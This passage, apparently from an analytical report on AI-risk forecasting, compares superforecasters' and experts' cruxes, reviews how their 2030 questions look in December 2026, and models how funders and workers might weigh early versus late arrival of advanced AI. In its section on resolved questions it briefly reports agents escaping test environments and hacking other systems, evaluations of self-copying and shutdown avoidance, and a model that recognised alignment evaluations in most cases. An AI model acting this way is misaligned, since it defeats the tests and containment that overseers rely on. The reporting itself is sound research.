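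Even so, it would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. In one such pair, the sceptic's forecast was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If they didn't, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecast put the chance of finding these abilities at 22%, so the expected narrowing is about one point.

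Most of the agreement would therefore come from years passing without bad news. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if the evaluators found these abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

Several of the most discussed questions were weak cruxes. Six scored zero for the median person in both groups. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps by itself, and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Questions about AI's ability to write code, control robots and solve new mathematical problems also scored zero for the median sceptic, and less than half a percent for the median concerned participant.

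Participants gave sensible reasons for ignoring economic growth. American growth exceeded 4% in the late 1990s without advanced AI. Strong growth caused by AI could also mean either that systems had become more powerful or that people had learned to control them well enough to make money from them. But a question about much faster growth, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, got the concerned group's highest score, 8.93%.

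Participants also had strong cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds, but these differed from person to person. The scores for typical members therefore don't show them. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own best question, the median score was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

Among the questions resolving by 2030, each group would learn most from seeing people it trusted change their minds. For sceptics, the top question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The answer to that question would not change the median sceptic's view, and it would widen the gap between the groups more than the answer to any other question. These choices give researchers little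 to investigate, because they don't show what evidence would persuade the superforecasters or the alignment researchers.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups also gave similar chances that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. They disagreed about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Learning when AGI will arrive would therefore leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

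The researchers traced part of the disagreement to how much people trust long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned participants may rely on theory out of necessity rather than taste, because anyone predicting a break with history needs it to explain why history is a bad guide. Another replied that long arguments about the future have usually been wrong all the same, and that an argument's failure to persuade a group of good forecasters should count against it.

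Each side had only 11 people, so most of the rankings could easily change if the study were repeated. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on each of most questions. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were AI specialists, so nobody can tell whether the groups disagreed because of their forecasting skill, their professional knowledge or the people they associate with.

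### When a belief moves and the choice does not

One of the sceptics wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If that is right, a discovery that moved an official's estimate from one figure to the other should have no effect on policy, even though it would be a huge change in the official's view.

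Suppose an official counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10,000 units. A testing rule would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 5 units. She puts the risk at 13%, and a proposed study is equally likely to raise her estimate to 25% or lower it to 1%. The study would score about 20%, higher than any group's average for any question in *Conditional Trees*. But the rule would prevent an expected loss of 250 units at a 25% risk and 10 units at a 1% risk. She should adopt it either way, so the study has no value for this decision.

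Another official puts the risk at 1% and is considering a licensing scheme that would also remove a tenth of the risk, but costs 11 units. At 1% the scheme is worth 10 units, so he should turn it down. Suppose a study is equally likely to move his estimate to 1.2% or 0.8%. At 1.2% the scheme is worth 12 units, so he should adopt it and gain 1 unit. This happens half the time, so the study is worth half a unit to him, even though it would score only about 0.4%, which is hardly worth a forecaster's time.

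The difference is where each official's estimate starts relative to the point at which the best choice changes, which informativeness doesn't take into account. An unknown can score zero on informativeness and still matter a great deal to someone. For example, learning whether the US government will require testing before release would not have changed the typical participant's estimate of catastrophe, but it would help an AI company decide how many evaluators to hire for 2028.

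The scores are also a poor guide to which policies would help. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated each event as evidence about the kind of world they were in and did not try to isolate its effects. A strict new AI law could make a forecaster more worried because governments rarely pass such laws until something has gone wrong, even if she thinks the law itself reduces risk. A legislator could then mistake her answer for opposition to the law.

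A question can also score low because the event it asks about is unlikely, even if that event would change forecasters' minds considerably. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but gave this only a 0.2% chance, so the question scored about 0.01%. A forecaster with limited time can reasonably skip it, but a government drawing up emergency plans can't, because it is planning for the case in which the event happens.

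A high score is still useful to people whose decisions depend on the overall level of risk and whose estimates are close to the level at which they would choose differently. This might include someone deciding whether to leave another career for AI safety. For most other decisions, the score can suggest which questions to examine, but it takes a separate calculation to tell whether the answers would change the decision.

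### What has happened to the questions since 2023

Most of the questions resolve in 2030 or later, but several already look very different. The table gives the median forecasts and scores from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second.

| Event by 2030 | Chance given in 2023 | Score | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% and 20% | 0.29% and 0 | AI has settled several famous open problems |
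| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% and 1% | 1.35% and 0.90% | Agents have escaped test environments and hacked other systems |
| US government requires testing before release | 80% and 10% | 0 and 0 | Bills before Congress, none of them law |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% and 5% | 0.67% and 0.01% | Investment is booming |
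| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% and 10% | 0 and 0 | Small effect from AI so far |

The clearest surprise is in mathematics. Besides the unit distance conjecture, AI has helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing algebra problem, by finding a counterexample that the mathematician Terence Tao discussed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026). Both groups had thought it unlikely that AI would solve new problems by 2030, but they also said that being wrong about this should barely change their risk estimates. The median concerned participant's estimate would stay at 20% if AI solved such problems and be about 24% if it didn't. The median sceptic's would be 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't.

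Forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics before. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reported that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores on the 2026 Olympiad, at least nine years before the superforecasters' date and four before the experts'.

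Revenue has also grown quickly. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The question in *Conditional Trees* resolves yes only if revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years until 2030, so it is still open but on course for a yes. In 2023 the superforecasters gave that a 33% chance and said a yes would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 2.5 on average. If they meant that, the growth so far should already have raised their estimate somewhat.

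The evaluation question is harder to judge. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. Hacking would help a model with every part of the METR question. But the question also requires that a model be able to acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the outside world, and a break-in doesn't show that it can do either.

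Evaluations that find no dangerous abilities have meanwhile become harder to trust. Most of the expected agreement came from the case in which evaluators searched until 2030 and found none. The UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If models can tell when they are being tested, a clean result should reassure the concerned group less than they assumed in 2023.

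The economic and policy questions have changed less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, in what is set to be one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. A collapse in investment, which would have reassured sceptics, therefore looks unlikely. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before Congress in early December, and none had become law.

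This record doesn't clearly favour either camp. The sceptics gave new mathematics twice the probability that the concerned group did, and the superforecasters were more confident about revenue than the worried experts. Todd found that across 18 months of AI forecasts, both superforecasters and AI experts expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute left open how much a good record on events in the 2020s should increase trust in a forecast for 2100. A forecaster who expected capabilities to advance too slowly has a reason to move her dates earlier. Whether she should also raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how much that estimate relied on those dates.

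To check whether people update as they said they would, researchers have to ask them again. Two of the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the forecasters changed their estimates because of events or because of the exercise of thinking through scenarios.

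One-off surveys are even worse for this purpose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date AI researchers gave for AGI moved from 2061 to 2047 between two surveys. It leaves open whether progress caused the shift or whether experts tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions the same group so that researchers can track how each person's views change.

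A date alone, such as the median of 2050 that the institute reported in June, can't show which events moved the panel. LEAP could show this if members predicted how much a given result would change their estimate of risk and the institute compared those predictions with their later estimates. This would test the assumption behind both 2024 studies that people can predict their own updates. One reason to doubt that assumption is that many of the forecasters in *Conditional Trees* at first gave probabilities that contradicted each other.

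### Which risks a larger panel puts first

Extinction and permanent collapse are only two of the risks from advanced AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

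Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm in the following five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

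| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

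The experts rated these five risks the most severe, with almost no difference between them. The margins of error on the chances of catastrophe also overlap, so the study does not support putting weapons ahead of concentrated power. It better supports treating the five as a group that deserves early attention. When all the experts, whatever their speciality, picked the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24%.

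The probabilities are much higher than those from the institute's studies, mainly because the threshold is much lower and includes a $100 billion loss. Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The panel may also lean towards worry, since some members volunteered and all of them rated their own subjects. Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

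A severity ranking also doesn't show which unknowns to investigate. If every credible estimate puts cyberattacks near the top, a funder can pay for defences without waiting for a better estimate. She would learn more from studying a risk whose priority is uncertain, such as overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth for severity.

Comparing the two scenarios gives her weak evidence that work on competition achieves more. Mitigation cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, to 7%, while environmental harm and unemployment with inequality stayed at 12% and 11%. The evidence is weak because the experts may have imagined quite different policies as practical mitigation, and because risks that start higher have more room to fall. The study also did not cover how hard each risk would be to reduce or what reducing it would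 cost, so she can't tell where her next million dollars would do the most good.

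## Weighing early and late arrival by likelihood and leverage

A funder deciding how to spend her next million dollars needs to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much the money would achieve if it happened, which is called leverage. Most of the argument about AI timelines concerns likelihood, but leverage can easily differ several-fold between advanced AI arriving in two years and arriving in fifteen. A difference that large can change which scenario she should prioritize.

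### Odds times leverage

Suppose AI will arrive either early or late, and each kind of work is useful only in the case it was meant for. With leverage measured per unit of work, the expected value of a unit aimed at early arrival is:

Value(early) = P(early) × Leverage(early)

The same holds for late arrival. Dividing one by the other gives:

Value(early) ÷ Value(late) = [P(early) ÷ P(late)] × [Leverage(early) ÷ Leverage(late)]

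Under Cotton-Barratt's rule, the ratio of the values equals the odds ratio times the leverage ratio. His slides give an example of each factor. Machine learning deserved attention because it was the likely route to advanced AI, and unexpectedly short timelines did because of leverage.

If early arrival has a 10% chance, the odds are 1 to 9. If work aimed at early arrival also has 20 times the leverage of work aimed at late arrival, a unit of it is worth 20/9, or about 2.2, times as much. The two would be worth the same at a leverage ratio of 9.

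That calculation applies to one more unit of work, and leverage falls as people use up the best opportunities, so it doesn't follow that everyone should prepare for early arrival. Ord describes a common assumption, logarithmic returns, under which the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the work already done. A community then does best by dividing its effort in proportion to probability times starting leverage, because one more unit of work is then worth the same in either scenario. In the example, that ratio is 0.1 × 20 to 0.9 × 1, or 2 to 0.9, so early arrival gets 69% of the effort even though it probably won't happen.

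### What makes leverage high or low

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), lists nine reasons why work might achieve more in one case than in the other.

| Consideration | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neglectedness | Early | Fewer people will have had the chance to work on the problem |
| Predictability | Early | It is easier to foresee who will build the systems, and how |
| Firefighting | Early | If the overall risk is low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrival |
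| Option value | Early | Someone with plans for early arrival can switch to later ones more easily than the reverse |
| Career capital | Late | Many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later |
| Serial dependencies | Late | Some work needs many steps in order, or years of compounding growth |
| Political tractability | Late | A later US administration may be more open to AI safety rules |
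| Playing to your outs | Late | If the overall risk is very high, survival probably depends on late arrival |
| Flourishing futures | Late | The very best outcomes may need more time to prepare |

Neglectedness is the easiest of these to quantify. In a note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor say that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If the total stock of safety work grows at the same rate, it will be 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. With logarithmic returns, an extra year of one person's research would then be worth more by the same factor if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035. The difference is larger still if governments take up the problem in the meantime.

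This advantage applies to people whose contribution stays the same size. If a funder's investments and the field both grow by 10% a year, she can fund the same share of the work in 2035 as she can now, so the factor of 2.1 doesn't apply to her. A student may gain by waiting. Todd, in *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, puts the possible gain from building up skills, organisations or movements at about tenfold.

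Neglectedness may also rise again if AI arrives very late. One answer in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, an early forum discussion of the problem, suggested that AI could go through a long slump, and that people would then have stopped thinking about its dangers or would dismiss those who had warned of them. Assuming a smooth growth rate excludes this possibility.

Leverage also depends on how well people can aim their work. For a 2028 arrival, they know roughly which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. Many safety researchers already work at or with those companies, which makes the companies more likely to adopt their findings. In his essay for Forethought, Ord describes how much could differ by 2035. An investment bubble might have burst and eliminated today's leading companies. American export controls might have pushed China into building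 its own chip industry, which could be strong after 13 years of development, and China might have invaded Taiwan, the West's main source of chips. Unemployment might be in double digits, and voters might be ready to accept AI laws that no politician would propose today.

Ord concludes that someone planning for late arrival should be less keen on projects tailored to today's world and more open to ones that couldn't work yet. His examples also show that a less predictable world isn't always harder to influence. By 2035, a company whose models a researcher designed safeguards for may no longer exist, but strict AI laws may have become easier to pass.

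### The S-shaped success curve

Work achieves little in a world that is almost sure to be fine, and little in one that is almost sure to be ruined. The usual way to express this is an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, with the effort and other advantages on the side of safety along the bottom and the chance of success, p, up the side. It rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top:

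p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here x is the logarithm of the odds of success. The model assumes that a unit of work adds the same amount to x wherever the world starts, which is the same as multiplying the odds by a fixed factor. The effect on the probability itself is the slope of the curve:

dp/dx = p(1 − p)

The slope is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.01, so the same work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%.

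| Chance of success before the work | p(1 − p) | Gain from improving the odds by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The curve explains why people with opposite views about the danger should lean towards opposite dates. Suppose an optimist gives humanity a 75% chance of surviving early arrival and a 98% chance of surviving late arrival. The slopes are 0.19 and 0.02, so judged by slope alone, work aimed at early arrival has almost ten times the leverage. If she also gives early arrival a 30% chance, her overall estimate of doom is about 9%, and 84% of that comes from the early case. This is what Delaney means by firefighting. He suggests that for someone who thinks the risk is low, the typical doomed world might be one where AI arrives at the 20th percentile of the forecast, the date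 by which it has a 20% chance of arriving.

A pessimist might give humanity a 1% chance if AI comes early and a 20% chance if it comes late. The slopes are now 0.01 and 0.16, so work aimed at late arrival has 16 times the leverage. Late arrival is the pessimist's equivalent of an "out" in poker, a card that could still win the hand, and a player who is behind should play as if an out is coming.

Someone between them gives 30% for early arrival and 70% for late. The slope is 0.21 in both cases, so the level of risk gives no reason to prefer either. The optimist, the pessimist and the person in between all believe that early arrival is more dangerous, but its effect on priorities depends on which of the two chances is closer to 50%.

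In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ben Garfinkel gives similar advice without the mathematics. He separates worlds where we are safe whatever we do, worlds where we are doomed whatever we do, and "tightrope" worlds where the outcome depends on us. He advises people working to reduce the risk to mostly assume that they are in a tightrope world.

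His division also shows how the formula can mislead. A forecaster might say 50% because she thinks the outcome is finely balanced, or because she thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and doesn't know which. If she puts half her probability on worlds with a 99% chance of success and half on worlds with a 1% chance, her overall estimate is 50% but the average slope is only 0.01. She should apply the curve within each kind of world and then average, instead of putting her overall estimate into p(1 − p). In a reply included in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, MacAskill makes the related point that worlds where takeover is very likely or very unlikely, and nobody can change that, are of little interest to someone deciding what to do.

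Putting the parts together gives a rough formula for the leverage of one more unit of work:

Leverage ∝ (share of the work that turns out to be relevant) × (1 ÷ work already done) × p(1 − p) × (value of the future if the work succeeds)

Suppose work on early arrival is twice as likely to be relevant as work on late arrival, and only a quarter as much of it will have been done. Suppose also that the chance of success is 80% if arrival is early and 90% if it is late, which contributes a factor of 1.78, and that the future is worth 1.4 times as much after a late success. The leverage ratio is then 2 × 4 × 1.78 ÷ 1.4, or about 10, so the next unit of work should go to early arrival if its probability is above 9%. If work on early arrival is no more likely to be relevant, and half as much of it will have been done, the ratio falls to about 2.5 and the threshold rises to 28%. Both sets of guesses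 are reasonable, and many published forecasts of arrival in the next few years lie between 9% and 28%.

Delaney tentatively concludes that the reasons for focusing on early arrival are somewhat stronger, and suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast instead of the median. On Greenblatt's figures from April, that means planning for automated AI research around the start of 2029 instead of early 2031. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, since in principle people should weigh their effect at every date. He also thinks people should specialise even if they share a forecast, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts focusing on the earliest dates and school pupils on later ones.

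### A master's degree, recalculated

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay by Trevor Levin published by the funder Coefficient Giving, applies the idea to a career choice. Someone is deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until 2036, when the rest of her CV would matter more. If she plans around a single date for transformative AI, say the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because she gets either seven years of work without the degree or five years with it, each worth 1.4 years without it.

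Levin thinks plans should be based on when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out, rather than on the date an AI capability arrives. Some of those decisions come before companies automate AI research, and others come well after, when people decide how to use what the new systems can do. Levin takes rough weights for these decisions from a conversation with Greenblatt, and they fall noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Levin then multiplies each weight by an estimate of leverage, rescales the results to add up to 100%, and calls the resulting distribution "decision importance, adjusted for leverage", or DIAL.

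| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Adjusted share | Adjusted share at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 24% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 27% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% | 28% |

The four products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which add up to 103.3. Dividing each by that total gives the adjusted shares.

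In a simple version of the career choice, her work counts only towards decisions that people make while she is doing it. If she takes the degree, she gives up all the work she would have done before 2029 and gets 40% more done from 2029 to 2036. Without the leverage adjustment, she gives up 15 and gains 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18, so she should take the degree. With it, she gives up 45 and still gains 18, so she should go straight into a job. The degree would then have to double her effectiveness to break even.

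The multipliers have a weak basis. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey that Coefficient Giving ran among its own staff, and he says they may well be totally wrong. He keeps them because he finds the arguments for more extreme figures about as good as those for milder ones. The survey is also two years old. Someone preparing for arrival before 2029 had more than four years in 2024 and has two now, so a new project has less time to have any effect.

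The last column of the table halves the strength of the multipliers, so that decisions before 2029 get 1.5 and decisions after 2036 get two-thirds. Halving each multiplier would change nothing, because only the ratios between them matter. With the weaker multipliers, the largest share moves from the earliest period to the latest. She would still do better to skip the degree, but only narrowly, since taking it would mean giving up 22.5 to gain 18.

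If she accepts Levin's weights, she doesn't have to settle whether his factor of 3 is right. She only has to judge whether her work before 2029 would have at least 1.2 times the leverage of her work in the following eight years, the multiplier at which the better choice changes. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect her choice, because the degree no longer helps by then. The weights deserve as much scrutiny as the multipliers, though. If she gave the years before 2029 a weight of less than 6% and kept the weights for the two middle periods the same, the degree would be the better choice even if her work before 2029 had three times the leverage.

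Levin doesn't rule out taking a master's degree, although he is on a four-year leave from his own and will probably not go back. If AI arrives late, the degree will still be useful, whatever the world is like by then. Research designed for a late arrival is riskier, because researchers have to guess what that world will be like and compete with everyone who joins the field in the meantime.

### How much a prevented takeover is worth

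Levin's multipliers are based on how neglected each period is and how well people can aim their work. They leave out the last part of leverage, the value of the future that the work would save. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a global dictatorship follows than if a free society does. In a January 2026 Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor try to estimate how that value varies with when advanced AI arrives.

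They separate two ways of improving the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from making a takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI. Their definitions appear in a footnote to the forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*. Let p be the chance of avoiding takeover and v the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale from 0 for the value after a takeover to 1 for the best achievable future. Stars mark the values after the best use of one's resources:

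Takeover impact = (p* − p) × v

Trajectory impact = p × (v* − v)

The expected value of the future is p × v. Work against takeover raises p, and work on the trajectory raises v. A gain in either is worth more when the other is higher. If p is 0.8 and v is 0.25, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.0025, and raising v by one point adds 0.008. So a person working against takeover should look for arrival dates at which v would be high, and a person working on the trajectory should look for dates at which p would be high.

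To estimate v, MacAskill and Taylor considered worlds where full automation of AI research arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each of them gave probabilities for four things that have to go right, assuming in each estimate that the earlier things had gone right. Extreme concentration of power here means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Reflection could fail if people lock in their values too soon, and bargaining could fail if groups with different values make threats instead of trades.

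| Must go right | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

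The 2035 value is 1.29 times the 2027 value on Taylor's figures and 1.54 times on MacAskill's. If the two dates are equally likely, someone working against takeover should therefore prefer the 2027 case only if she could reduce the risk at least 29% more there on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she would have to reduce the risk about 2.6 or 3.1 times as much in the 2027 case.

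Taylor's four factors for 2045 are 0.75, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40, which multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14 as printed. Correcting this lowers her ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75, so 2045 is less far behind 2035. Her ranking doesn't change, with 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 last. MacAskill's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.042, and rounding can explain the difference from the printed 0.043.

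MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates differ more in overall size than in how they change with the date. Her figure for 2035 is four times his, mostly because he thinks good enough values are rare. A difference that applies equally to every date cancels out of the ratios between dates, so people who disagree about how good the future is likely to be can still agree on which date to prepare for.

The ratios are fragile. According to the note, the risk of extreme concentration of power does the most to lower the value of early arrival, but that row of Taylor's table accounts for only about 5% of a gap of roughly 30%. Most of the gap comes from the last two rows, where less extreme concentration also counts and where Taylor describes her numbers as "illegible guesses". MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the final row. If Taylor had put her last two figures for 2027 eight points higher,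 at 65% and 58%, early arrival would have come out ahead of arrival in 2035.

MacAskill and Taylor first expected late arrival to lead to the best futures, because early arrival seemed so chaotic. After working through the numbers, they were unsure which date would lead to the best ones. Considering China changed their minds most. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States beats China to AGI at 95% if AGI arrives in 2027, 80% if it arrives in 2035 and 50% if it arrives in 2045, and he thinks extreme concentration of power is much more likely if China dominates. Someone who expects China to stay behind, or who is more worried about an American coup, would get different ratios from the same table.

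The method is more useful than the numbers. Before the note, the usual argument for focusing on early arrival was that takeover is more likely then and fewer people are preparing for it. Both points concern p* − p, the amount by which work can reduce the risk, not v.

For trajectory work, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for dates around 2045. They think the chance of avoiding takeover is higher then, because society will have put more money and knowledge into preventing one and progress after automation will probably be slower. A counterargument is that today's models absorb a good deal about human values from human writing, while a later type of AI might learn by winning simulated games and be much harder to align.

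It is less clear whether people could also improve the future more at a later date. They would understand the problem better, since researchers have only recently begun to study dangers such as AI-assisted coups in depth, but they would have less influence over whoever was building the systems. A concern that few people share, such as the welfare of digital minds, might be considered today at a company with sympathetic researchers but ignored in a government project in 2045.

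### Where Ord and Greenblatt part

Ord and Greenblatt both accept that the arrival date of advanced AI is very uncertain and that leverage is higher if it arrives early, but they give different advice. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that governments, universities and civil society should hedge more against AI coming soon, by doing more work for that case than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far in preparing for early arrival. In a forum comment, he calls their focus on early dates "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet" and says they do too little for the half of cases in which AI arrives after their median date.

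Part of his argument is that the risk of being too late reduces a project's value by less than people assume. He estimates about a one in five chance of transformative AI in the next five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He accepts that neglectedness now can matter more than this loss. He still guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

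Applying Levin's threefold multiplier to Ord's example shows how much neglectedness could matter. If work has three times the leverage in the one case in five where AI arrives within five years, that case gets a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the rest get 0.8. The slow project then keeps 57% of its value instead of 80%, so it has to be 1.75 times as good as a project that pays off at once, rather than 1.25 times. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and many slow projects would meet either threshold.

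Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of the essay, including its main claim, but that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should still focus on early arrival. He gave three reasons. Work on early arrival has more leverage, because it is more neglected, is easier to aim, addresses a more dangerous situation, and deals with close, concrete problems that people think about more clearly. Early arrival is also quite likely, and he forecasts even odds of it within five years. Finally, work designed for early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but the reverse is less true.

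The seven-year gap between their medians overstates how much they differ on dates. By the weights Greenblatt gave Levin, half of the important decisions will still be ahead at the end of 2034, which is much closer to Ord's median of 2038.

A larger disagreement is over carry-over, meaning how useful work aimed at early arrival would be if AI comes late, and vice versa. Cotton-Barratt's simple rule ignores this. If the chance of early arrival is 25% and neither kind of work is any use in the other case, early work needs three times the leverage of late work to be worth as much. It needs only 1.5 times the leverage if it keeps 60% of the value of late work when AI comes late, while late work keeps 20% of the value of early work when AI comes early. If both keep 20%, early work again needs three times the leverage. If carry-over is as uneven as Greenblatt believes, a modest advantage in leverage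 is enough to justify his advice.

Ord gives reasons to expect less carry-over from work on early arrival to a world where AI arrives late. Plans built around today's companies and politicians may be useless in 2035, and people who have warned of imminent danger for years may be ignored. He therefore advises against saying things now that would discredit the field if AI came late, and against compromising one's values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. One reader told Greenblatt that work on early arrival can also do direct harm, since AI companies use the claim that powerful AI is coming soon to justify building it themselves. Carry-over probably differs a lot between kinds of work. A method for monitoring AI agents could be useful across many arrival dates, but a close relationship with one administration's officials may be of little use after the next election.

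Greenblatt and Ord may also disagree about what the work is for. The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously is that much of the field's effort should go into making the future better if no takeover happens, and that this work has more leverage at later dates. MacAskill and Taylor's model supports the second claim. Greenblatt was very unsure but did not accept either claim, so the model's implications for takeover matter more to him than its implications for trajectories.

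Ord and Greenblatt are also answering different questions, since Ord is judging the field's present mix of work and Greenblatt is saying what most people should focus on. Their views can be compared by assuming that returns to work are logarithmic and that work has three times the leverage if advanced AI arrives in the next five years. Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival in that period would then justify aiming 43% of the field's work at it, and Greenblatt's one-in-two chance would justify 75%. If the present share is above 75%, both should want some people to move to work aimed at later dates, and if it is below 43%, both should want more people working on early ones. They would recommend moving people in opposite directions only if the share is between those two figures.

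Nobody seems to know what the share is. Ord says it is hard to see the field's whole portfolio, Levin suspects the mix is close to his adjusted distribution, and Delaney suggests that someone work it out. A survey of what people in the field are working on, and which arrival dates they are planning for, could show whether Ord and Greenblatt need to settle their disagreement about timelines before anyone changes jobs.

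## Which work to do now and which to leave for later

People who agree on how to divide effort between early and late arrival of advanced AI can still disagree about the order of the work. If it arrives in 2040, there are about 14 years to prepare. Some of the preparation would go better in 2035, when researchers can see what kind of system they are dealing with, but some would be too late by then. Because planners don't know the arrival date, they can't schedule the work by counting back from it. They have to weigh the drawbacks of starting each task too late against those of starting it too soon.

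### Five effects of timing

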